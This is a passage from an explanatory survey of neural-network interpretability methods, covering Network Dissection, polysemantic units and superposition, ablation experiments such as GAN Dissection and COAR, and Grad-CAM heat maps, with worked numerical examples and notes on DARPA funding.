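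This is good evidence that training tends to line up nameable concepts with individual units, but it does not show that each unit has only one meaning. The method keeps only a unit's best label, so a unit that responds to two concepts can still count as a detector for one of them. The comparison was also only with random mixtures of units, and carefully chosen mixtures might be easier to name than either random mixtures or individual units.

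### From labelled units to a sentence

DARPA began funding this line of work late. The 2014 paper acknowledges the NSF, the Office of Naval Research and several companies. The conference paper on Network Dissection acknowledges the NSF, a Defense Department fellowship and companies including Toyota and Google. Neither names a DARPA award. The extended version names XAI award FA8750-18-C-0004, which probably belonged to Raytheon BBN's team, since MIT was a partner on that team. DARPA therefore helped pay for extending the method, including the use of labelled units to explain single predictions, but apparently not for inventing it.

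Raytheon BBN wanted such explanations for its Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS), which was to answer questions about pictures. An explanation could name the concepts matched to the most influential units. For example, such a system might answer that a photograph shows a motorcycle and add that it found wheels and handlebars. EQUAS also used Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from derivatives.

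Explaining an answer in terms of named units requires knowing what each unit responds to and how much it influenced that answer. Network Dissection supplies only the first, as a label. The influence is easy to calculate if the last step is a simple weighted sum. Suppose the wheel unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 towards "motorcycle", while a sky unit has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1. The wheel unit adds 6 to the score and the sky unit adds 0.5, so the explanation should mention the wheels, even though the sky unit had the higher activation. For units in earlier layers, the effect passes through further nonlinear steps, so the result again depends on whether influence is measured with derivatives or ablation.

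An explanation that names more units is also more likely to contain a wrong label. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, counting only units that people could describe. If the errors are independent, an explanation that names three units would have all three labels right only about 36% of the time, and readers couldn't tell from the wording when one was wrong.

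### Combinations and free text

Researchers have since tried to label units with more than single words from a fixed list. In a 2020 paper, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas kept the IoU score but joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with the single concepts that fit a unit best, then adds one term at a time and keeps the most promising combinations. A unit that fires on lakes and rivers but not on swimming pools could get the label "water AND NOT pool".

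Combining labels can also reveal a second meaning that a single label would hide. Suppose a unit marks 40 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and the labels "cat" and "car" each cover 50 pixels with no overlap. The IoU is 20/70, or 0.29, for either label alone, and 40/100, or 0.4, for "cat OR car". Network Dissection would report only whichever single word scored slightly higher. However, a longer formula has more ways to fit, and OR can join any two concepts. A better score for "cat OR car" therefore does not show whether the unit has two meanings or a single meaning that the vocabulary lacks.

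In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues dropped the list with MILAN, a system that writes a phrase describing the image regions where a unit fires most. They trained it on human-written descriptions. Ordinary captioning systems tend to produce phrases that suit almost any picture, such as "an object". To avoid this, MILAN favours phrases that are likely for the unit's images but unlikely in general. It searches for the description d that maximises log p(d | images) − λ log p(d), where λ sets how strongly to penalise generic phrases.

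Free-text descriptions can cover concepts missing from a fixed list, but IoU can't check them because there are no labelled pixels to compare with the phrase. For language models, researchers check a description by how well it predicts the unit's activations on various texts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a unit's behaviour into separate components, describe them, and revise the descriptions using the real activations. It splits the behaviour because many units in language models fire on several unrelated patterns, which one short description cannot cover. Across three open language models, NeuronScope's descriptions correlated better with the activations than those from methods that make a single attempt.

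### Units with several meanings

The standard example of such a polysemantic unit comes from Inception v1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A forum post, *what are polysemantic neurons*, explains why researchers did not think the unit was detecting a single concept that cats and cars share. If it responded to sleekness, for example, images of other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it strongly. According to the post, researchers had run tests of this kind and found only cats and cars.

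The rotation experiment shows one way polysemantic units can arise. Each concept may have a clean direction in the layer that doesn't line up with the units. In that case, a researcher who found the right rotation could separate the concepts.

Superposition is a more troublesome explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units, so no rotation can give each concept its own unit. The network can do this because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other.

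For example, two units can represent five concepts. Their activations are the two coordinates of a point on a graph and, for simplicity, can be negative. Each concept is assigned an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows 72 degrees apart. If only a dog is present, the activations are the coordinates of the tip of the "dog" arrow. A later layer can measure each concept by how far the point lies along its arrow, which gives 1 for "dog", 0.31 for the concepts on either side, and a negative number for the other two. The dog stands out clearly, but each unit is polysemantic. If the "dog" arrow lies along the first unit's axis, that unit has a positive activation for three of the five concepts.

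Problems arise when two concepts appear together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which the "apple" arrow lies between the "dog" and "heart" arrows. Adding those two arrows gives a point on the "apple" arrow, so the later layer would measure 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 for each of the concepts actually present.

Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a tiny network to store 400 features with 30 units. When many features were present at once, the network gave individual features their own units. As the features became rarer, it stored more features than it had units. This shows that training can produce superposition in a network built with too few units, but it doesn't establish whether superposition explains polysemantic units in large networks.

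An experiment in the extended Network Dissection paper gives weak, indirect evidence for superposition. Zhou and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, at about the same accuracy. Going up to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. This is roughly what one would expect if 256 units had been too few for the concepts the task required. The evidence is weak because having more units also gives more chances for one of them to pass the 0.04 cut-off.

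### The cat-and-car unit reconsidered

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its best-known example, the cat-and-car unit. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the unit famous, and he now thinks it responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the unit also fires on V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not.

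These examples are the kind of evidence the sleekness test needed, since a unit for V shapes should respond to a pool table and a unit for cats and cars should not. They may not settle the question, though. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. A proper test would have to compare cats and cars with equally pointed objects of other kinds. If the cats and cars still produced much higher activations, the V shape would only partly explain the unit's response.

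Older results make Cammarata's reading more plausible. Bau and colleagues had found a unit in GoogLeNet (Inception v1) that fired on both white ellipsoids and jets, and they treated it as a generalisation. The extended paper also followed AlexNet's units as the network switched from recognising objects to recognising scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 117 changed their label. One went from white dogs to waterfalls, which makes more sense if the unit responds to white, textured patches than if the label is what it means. Only eight of the 117 changes had no clear similarity of shape, texture, colour or object type, so nouns may be a poor way to describe what these units do.

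Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models, describing a process called recursive generalisation in which a unit starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones. One unit began with the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". The full phrase does not contain "iy", so it looks unrelated unless one knows about the "diy" step. On this account, the network is grouping similar things, unlike in superposition, where it groups unrelated things that seldom occur together.

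In *I Can See Everything*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one direction of a unit's activation, positive or negative. If so, a unit with one function when positive and a quite different one when negative would count as two single-function poles, and the share of whole units with a single function would be lower than 90%.

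Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The standard for success may explain much of it, because the new figure depends on what counts as one main meaning and how many offshoots a unit may have before it counts as having two. As thezvi points out, going from 1.7% in one model to 90% in another is also not a like-for-like improvement.

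IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A loose definition is a problem because people are good at finding a theme in examples they have already seen. One of Cammarata's units supposedly tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. With descriptions that flexible, almost any set of examples might seem to have something in common. A fair test would be to fix the description first and then use it to predict the unit's activations on new inputs, including some chosen to try to prove it wrong. Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper, which could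 include such tests.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers could understand part of what a unit does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A unit for pointed objects could be harmless on its own but contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a unit for socks. Neither label would reveal the plan, because the plan would depend on how later layers use the two activations together.

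## Removing or changing parts of a network and watching the answer

A label such as "lamp" doesn't show whether a unit affects the network's answer, so researchers also remove or change parts of the network and compare the answers before and after. DARPA-funded teams began with whole layers and moved on to single filters.

### Cutting a network at a layer

One simple experiment is to remove a network's last layers and measure how well the rest performs. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did this with R-CNN, an object-finding system that DARPA helped fund. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object and stretches each to 227 by 227 pixels. It then runs them through five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the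 entire previous layer. A separate classifier for each kind of object then computes a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.

To compare layers, the team also trained these classifiers on activations from earlier in the network, which had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The table gives the mean average precision for 20 kinds of object. This score, out of 100, is higher when a system finds more of the objects and ranks them above false alarms. For the last column, the team also fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new task.

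| Activations taken from | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| First fully connected layer | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Second fully connected layer | 44.7 | 54.2 |

Before fine-tuning, R-CNN detected objects slightly better without its last layer, which holds about 16.8 million weights, or 29% of the network's total. Removing both fully connected layers lowered the score by only half a point, even though the convolutional layers hold just 6% of the weights. After fine-tuning, the last layer added 1.1 points. Fine-tuning raised the score by 9.5 points when R-CNN used features from the last layer, but by only 3.1 when it used features from the last convolutional layer. Girshick and his co-authors took this as a sign that the convolutional features are general, and that the later layers mostly learn how to combine them for a particular task.

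These scores show how useful a layer is to a new classifier, which may differ from how the original network used it.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how specialised each layer is. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze their weights, added untrained layers on top and trained only the added layers on B. If the combined network is as accurate as network B, the copied layers must be about as useful for B as for A.

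A drop in accuracy could have another cause, so the team ran a control. They copied the first layers of network B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the same task that B had already learned. Accuracy did not fall when they copied one or two layers, but it fell when they copied between three and six, and most at four and five. In those cases, the new upper layers could not relearn a solution that the network had already found. Yosinski and his co-authors concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that the cut had broken this "fragile co-adaptation".

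The control let the team separate the two causes. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation, and at layers 6 and 7 most came from specialisation. Specialisation mattered more when the tasks were less alike. In a second split, which put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the drop at the last copied layer was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Each network took about nine and a half days to train, so the team did few runs for each layer.

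The paper acknowledges DARPA project W911NF-12-1-0449 without naming a programme, along with NASA, the games company Ubisoft and two Canadian research funders.

In the control experiment, the copied layers had weights learned on the same task, but the network still did worse because the layers above them had changed. The results that follow therefore need to be read with caution, since a part of a network may not make a fixed contribution independent of the neighbouring parts it was trained with.

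### Switching off units in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the labelled units of Network Dissection affect a network's answer. They used VGG-16, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, and the team switched units off by setting their activations to zero. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so it could not compensate for the missing units.

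For each kind of scene, the researchers removed one unit at a time and ranked the 512 units by how much worse the network became at telling that scene from all the others. They then removed whole groups from the top or bottom of the ranking. They made the ranking with the training images and measured the damage on different ones, so that units ranked highly by luck would not appear important.

For ski resorts, the four most important units were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing these and other units.

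| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski-resort test gives ski resorts and other scenes equal weight, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4% before the removal of 20 units means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts, and its score of 53.5% afterwards means about 7%. Removing the units therefore eliminated most of its ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected the other scenes.

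In the last row, only the 20 most important units were left, and the network still did nearly as well on ski resorts, although it could recognise almost nothing else. So the 20 units were necessary for this class and nearly sufficient. The pattern held across all 365 kinds of scene. Removing a scene's top 20 units brought accuracy down to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

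Ranking units by removing them one at a time can underrate units that duplicate each other. The two redundant stripe units from the first section would both rank at the bottom, because removing either one alone changes nothing. But if many such pairs had been important for recognizing ski resorts, removing the bottom 492 units together would have done far more damage than it did.

The team also found supporting evidence by altering images instead of removing units. They changed a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network answered "bedroom". The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads began to fire where none of these appeared. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those ranked as important in the removal test for the old answer or the new one.

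The paper acknowledges the same XAI award as the extended version of Network Dissection.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

The same group had already removed units from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it is trained to make pictures that a second network misclassifies as real. The effects of an ablation are easy to see because the output is a picture. Removing a unit that helps to draw trees, for example, should leave fewer trees.

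The team measured a group of units' causal effect on trees by generating pictures with those units forced to zero, and again with them forced to a high value. A separate program labeled every pixel in each picture. The effect is the average difference in the number of tree pixels.

Finding the right group is harder, because a layer of 512 units contains about 4 × 10³⁵ possible groups of 20, far too many to try. Bau and his co-authors assigned each unit a number from 0 (leave the unit alone) to 1 (force it fully on or off). They used derivatives to adjust all the numbers together to maximize the effect on trees, with a penalty for large numbers. The 20 units with the highest numbers formed the group. Because this search considers units together, it can in principle find units that matter only in combination.

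When Bau and his co-authors switched off 20 units in a network that generates pictures of conference rooms, most of the people, curtains or windows disappeared, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs, when targeted the same way, only became smaller and sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. They suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are optional, but that a conference room must have chairs. Their results also fit another explanation, that the generator uses many more than 20 units to draw chairs. In a generator of living rooms, for example, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas.

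A person looking through examples for about ten minutes could pick out 20 units that fired on visible flaws in the generated pictures. The team removed these units and measured how far the pictures were from real photographs, on a scale where lower is better. The distance fell from 43.16 to 27.14. In the study's best control, removing 20 units at random left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from removing those particular units.

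The team also forced 20 door units on at chosen spots in a picture. This usually produced a door when the spot was on the wall of a building, in a size and style that suited the building. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree, evidently because later layers cancelled the change. Whether door units produce a door therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

In the 2020 paper, the group chose units by their labels instead. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from 10,000 generated pictures of churches. The generator filled the gaps with walls and windows that could plausibly have been behind the trees. A good label was thus a useful guide to what a unit does, although almost half of the tree pixels remained.

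*GAN Dissection* acknowledges the XAI programme too, with an award number that seems to be a misprint of the one in the 2020 paper.

### A causal graph of the layers

Ablating units one by one shows the effect of each, but not how an effect in an early layer travels through the later ones. Charles River Analytics, the company that led one of the XAI teams, tried to trace the whole path. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) wanted to answer questions such as how likely a self-driving car would have been to turn right if there had been no pedestrian.

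The researchers used a four-step method to avoid altering raw activations. The units in a layer tend to rise and fall together in complicated ways, so changing one alone could produce a combination that no real image would cause, and the network's answer might be misleading. They also did not expect single units to mean much to a user.

1. At several layers, train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the layer's activations into a set of simpler maps and then rebuilds the activations from them. Training rewards maps that are smooth and mostly empty. It also heavily penalises any change in the network's final answer, so the maps must keep whatever the later layers need.
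2. Run many images through the network, setting each map to zero with a probability of 10%. Record which maps were zeroed and how the later maps and the final answer changed.
3. Reduce each map to its average, and call that average simply "high" or "low".
4. Fit a causal Bayesian network to the records. This is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables in the layer before.

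A user can then ask the graph about one picture. Suppose a map that responds to the outline of a person is high in this picture. Going by the earlier layers alone, the graph gives a probability of 0.80 that the network will answer "pedestrian". If the user sets the outline map to high, the probability rises to 0.93. The map's causal effect on this answer is the difference, 0.13. (The two probabilities are invented, but 0.13 is the effect that Harradon and his co-authors report for such a map on one of their pictures.)

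Across all the pedestrian pictures, the average effect of the outline map was 0.097, while that of a map that responded to feet was less than 0.001. The network therefore seems to depend on a person's outline but not their feet. People still had to work out what each map responded to by comparing pictures with similar maps.

This graph is closer to an explanation than a list of units is, because a user can ask about a particular answer. But there is little evidence that the graph is right. The paper gives a few example maps and one table of effects, and doesn't test how well the graph predicts the results of interventions not used to fit it. Step 3 could introduce many errors, because reducing a map to "high" or "low" discards where the concept was in the picture and how strongly it appeared. The autoencoders were also too simple to rule out unnatural activations, so the team only zeroed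 whole maps, which is still a form of ablation.

The work was funded by the XAI programme through an Air Force contract, and the authors called it an early investigation.

### Many random removals and a straight line

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents COAR, a method from MIT that predicts how a network's output for one picture would change if any given set of its parts were switched off. COAR gives each part a score and adds the scores to make the prediction, without using a graph.

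Suppose a network has two parts, A and B. Its output is 5 with both parts, 2 without A, 4 without B, and 1 without either. Removing A lowers the output by 3 whether or not B is there (from 5 to 2, or from 4 to 1), and removing B always lowers it by 1. The following formula therefore gives all four outputs exactly:

output = 1 + 3a + 1b

Here a is 1 if the network keeps A and 0 if it doesn't, and b does the same for B. Keeping A adds 3 to the output and keeping B adds 1. The network produces the remaining 1 without either.

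A real network has too many parts to test every combination. Shah and colleagues treated each of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50 image classifier as a part. For each picture, they switched off a random 5% of the filters by setting their weights to zero, and recorded the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. They did this for 100,000 random sets of filters, then used linear regression to find a score for each filter, plus a constant, that together best reproduced the recorded margins.

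The effects of removing filters from a deep network may not add up, so the team tested the scores on new random sets. The predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, which means the scores account for about 42% of the variation between random removals. That is a lot for such a simple formula, but it leaves more than half unexplained. Scoring each filter by removing it alone gave a correlation of only 0.34.

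COAR had an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted to the same kind of removal that the test used. Switching off 5% of the filters removes 1,136 at once. COAR therefore measures a filter's effect in a network that has already lost more than a thousand other filters, while removing one filter alone measures its effect in an intact network. Neither is the filter's true contribution, so a researcher has to decide which of the two effects to measure.

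The stripe units show how much this choice matters. The score is 1 if the network keeps either unit and 0 if it loses both. If all four combinations occur equally often, the best straight-line fit gives each unit 0.5, a sensible even split that removing one unit at a time fails to find. If each unit is instead missing only 5% of the time, the score is always 1 when h₁ is present and averages 0.95 when h₁ is missing, because it drops to 0 only when h₂ is also missing. The fit then gives h₁ only 0.05. COAR can tell a backup unit from an idle one, which gets 0, but at the rates that Shah and colleagues used, the backup's value would be barely higher.

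The team then used the scores to edit networks. To make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters that scored much higher on pictures of fences than on other pictures. Switching off eight of them cut accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. In another test, they trained a smaller network on pictures in which a blue square often accompanied aeroplanes. As a result, adding the square to any picture could mislead the network, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 37%. After the team switched off 25 filters, accuracy on pictures with the square rose to 84%.

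Shah and colleagues acknowledge DARPA contract HR001120C0015 but do not name a programme. Their work would fit GARD, since in two of their five editing experiments they defend a network against deception.

### Backup units

Removing a part of a network and watching the answer does not reliably show whether that part does the job. The answer may be unharmed even when the removed part normally does the job, mainly because backup units can take over.

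Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage a network to store the same information in more than one unit. It switches off a random fraction of the units at every training step, so a network that keeps a piece of information in only one unit will often lose it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reason that a network could reduce this risk by copying the information to a few other units, with only enough copies to survive the fraction that dropout removes.

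The researchers tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits. Some learned from correct labels, while others had to memorise random ones. The memorising networks lost little accuracy as the researchers switched off units, up to about the fraction that dropout had removed in training. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of the networks trained on correct labels. This would be expected if the memorising networks had made the minimum number of copies, but the experiment did not look for the copies directly.

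The GAN work also contains hints of backups. One unit in a generator of kitchens fired more strongly when the picture contained a large window, and a simple test of its activation identified such pictures 78.2% of the time. Yet the generator often drew windows when the unit was silent. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can draw them too. The unit could therefore play a part in drawing windows even if the generator still drew them after it was removed.

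Testing units in groups helps, as it did with the ski resorts, but only if the group contains all the backups. So finding that removing 20 units did no harm is weaker evidence than finding that removing them destroyed the answer.

### Activations the network has never had

An ablation test can also rank a useless unit as very important. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on every image, so it cannot help to tell one image from another. The next layer has learned to cancel this constant. It computes a score by adding the unit's activation to other evidence and subtracting 10. Setting the unit to zero therefore lowers the score by 10 on every image.

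Replacing the activation with its average would solve the problem here, since the average is 10 and the score would not change. But Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero. This is probably because ReLU makes zero a very common activation. If a unit's activation is usually zero and sometimes large, its average may be a value that it almost never has.

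Shah and colleagues write that ablation shifts activations away from their usual values rather than truly removing a part, and that COAR is meant to predict the effect of that shift. They also report that COAR works with other ways of switching parts off. This makes COAR more useful as a predictor, but it doesn't show that any of these methods reveals what a part does when the network is left unaltered.

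Controls are the best defence against the objection that removing units changes the output by creating unnatural activations. If unnatural activations had caused the changes in the GAN's pictures, removing 20 random units should also have changed the pictures' quality, but it did not. Removing the scene classifier's 20 ski-resort units barely affected its classification of other scenes, which would be surprising if zeroing those units had disrupted the later layers in general. Both results make it more likely that the targeted units had a specific function.

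### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues raised a different objection, to the habit of studying units that respond to one thing. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

For example, a unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that fires only on cats scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

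The researchers then tested whether more selective units mattered more by removing units one at a time and measuring how much the network's error rose. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In one that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet either.

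In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Bolei Zhou, David Bau and two colleagues studied what a single unit contributes to classification and which kinds of unit contribute most. The ski-resort experiment from 2020 suggests part of the answer. A unit could be vital to one class but look unimportant in the error over all classes together, which is what Morcos and colleagues measured. If recognition of real ski resorts falls from 63% to 7%, average accuracy over 365 kinds of scene falls by only about 0.15 percentage points.

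This reply works well for networks with hundreds of classes, but the network with the negative correlation had only ten. Losing one class entirely could lower its accuracy by up to ten points, which would be easy to notice.

A unit can match a concept without being selective for one class. A snow detector is useful for recognizing ski resorts and presumably several other scenes, so it would have a low class-selectivity score even if it responded only to snow. In the 2020 study, units important to many classes matched concepts best, and units important to only one class or none were harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not examined selectivity for features other than classes. Both findings could therefore be right, because a network may depend on units for features that many classes share but not on units for a single class.

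Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, agreed with Morcos and colleagues. They measured how independent each unit is of the others in its layer, and reported that interpretable units, by which they mean units highly selective for a class, are not critical to how well a network handles new images. Because of that definition, their result does not show that snow detectors are unimportant.

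### Finding a part and knowing where to edit

Researchers often check that they have found the right part of a network by editing it. If switching off eight filters stops a network from recognising fences, those filters seem to be where it recognises them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues examined this reasoning in language models, where researchers try to locate the part that holds a particular fact and then change the fact there. They found that locating a fact does not reveal the best place to edit it.

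They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, that the model has to be edited there to get the desired result, or that no other place would work better. All three limits apply to the fence experiment. Switching off the eight filters was enough to damage recognition of fences, but switching off a different eight might have done the same damage. Shah and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they say that switching off parts is probably not the most effective way to edit a network.

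An ablation can correctly identify a part of the network that an answer depends on without showing that this part is the best place to change the answer. Editing an earlier or later part may work better.

### Ablation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply these tests to much more than filters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input and that could have its own meaning. This includes mixtures of neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2018, Charles River's team similarly trained autoencoders to find more readable variables before intervening on them. Choosing better variables could reduce the problem of units with several meanings, but it doesn't rule out backups, and setting a feature to zero can still produce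 activations that no real input would cause.

Most of these experiments fall short of what AI Forge asks for, which includes predicting how a model's mechanisms behave under stress. COAR comes closest, because its predictions were tested on removals that had not been used to fit it. On a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and real margins fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when 15% of the filters were removed instead of the 10% used for fitting. The paper also reports that the scores remain predictive for unfamiliar kinds of picture. But an operator's model is more likely to receive an unexpected input with all its filters in place than to lose a random 15% of them, and COAR's scores describe only what would happen if some filters were switched off.

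## Tracing an answer back to a layer with derivatives

Ablation needs extra runs of the network for every part a researcher wants to test. Derivatives take much less computation because one backward pass covers every layer. Researchers combine these derivatives with the activations to draw a heat map over the input image, or use them to rank the hidden units. The result measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, not what would happen if a part were removed.

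### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the heat-map method that Raytheon BBN's team later used. The method draws a map for one class, such as "tiger cat", in four steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Work backwards from the class score to get its derivative at every position of every map. Average the derivatives over each map to get that map's weight.
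3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

If y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of map k at row i and column j, and each map has Z positions, the method is:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose a layer has two 2-by-2 maps. The first has an activation of 1 at top left, the second has an activation of 2 at bottom right, and all other activations are zero. From top left to bottom right, the derivatives are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the first map, and −0.6, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.2 for the second. Each map's weight is the average of its derivatives, which is 0.5 for the first and −0.25 for the second.

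| Position | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −0.25 | Total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heat map marks only the top left. The second map is active only at the bottom right, where its derivative is +0.2, so a slightly higher activation there would have raised the score. Grad-CAM still counts that activation as evidence against the class because the map's average derivative is negative.

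This can't happen in a network that averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum, because the derivative is the same at every position of a map. An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), works only on such networks, and Grad-CAM produces the same picture for them. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks without retraining them, but relies on an approximation to do so.

Step 4 can also hide evidence against the class. If the later layers simply added up the two maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the evidence for and against the class would cancel, giving a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but the heat map would still show a bright corner. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those positions probably belong to other objects. When they kept them, the method failed to locate the object in 75.0% of pictures, up from 59.7%. This is a good reason to drop them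 when locating an object, but not when explaining a close decision.

In the main test of Grad-CAM, the researchers drew a box around the largest bright area of each heatmap and compared it with boxes that people had drawn on ImageNet pictures. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for a method based on derivatives at the pixels. These figures include pictures that the network misclassified.

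Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM's heat maps by covering patches of 2,510 pictures and measuring how much the score changed. The heat maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the effects of covering patches. Guided backpropagation, which works back to the pixels but discards negative derivatives at every ReLU, reached 0.168. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the alternatives they tested. It may be, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the heat maps and the patch test often rank regions differently.

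The work became public in October 2016, seven months before the XAI teams started, so the programme cannot have paid for it.

### How the layer changes the picture

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so on a picture 224 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heat maps became progressively worse at locating a tiger cat as they applied it to earlier layers, even though those layers have finer grids.

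Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which helps explain why it works better on later convolutional layers. Suppose a picture contains a cat and a dog, and an early unit fires on vertical edges. The unit fires on both animals, so its weight can only brighten both sets of edges or neither. A later unit that fires on cat faces has a map that already separates the animals, so one weight is enough. The fully connected layers after the convolutional ones have no spatial positions, so Grad-CAM can't draw a map from them.

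Using the last convolutional layer is a compromise between information about what is in the picture and information about where it is. This choice does not measure how much that layer contributes to the answer compared with the others. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, and more where the network's grid size changed.

### Passing credit down the layers

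*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) replaces the derivative with a rule for sharing credit. The chosen class starts with a credit of 1. Each unit divides its credit among the units that feed it, in proportion to each feeding unit's activation times the weight of its connection. Units connected by negative weights get no credit.

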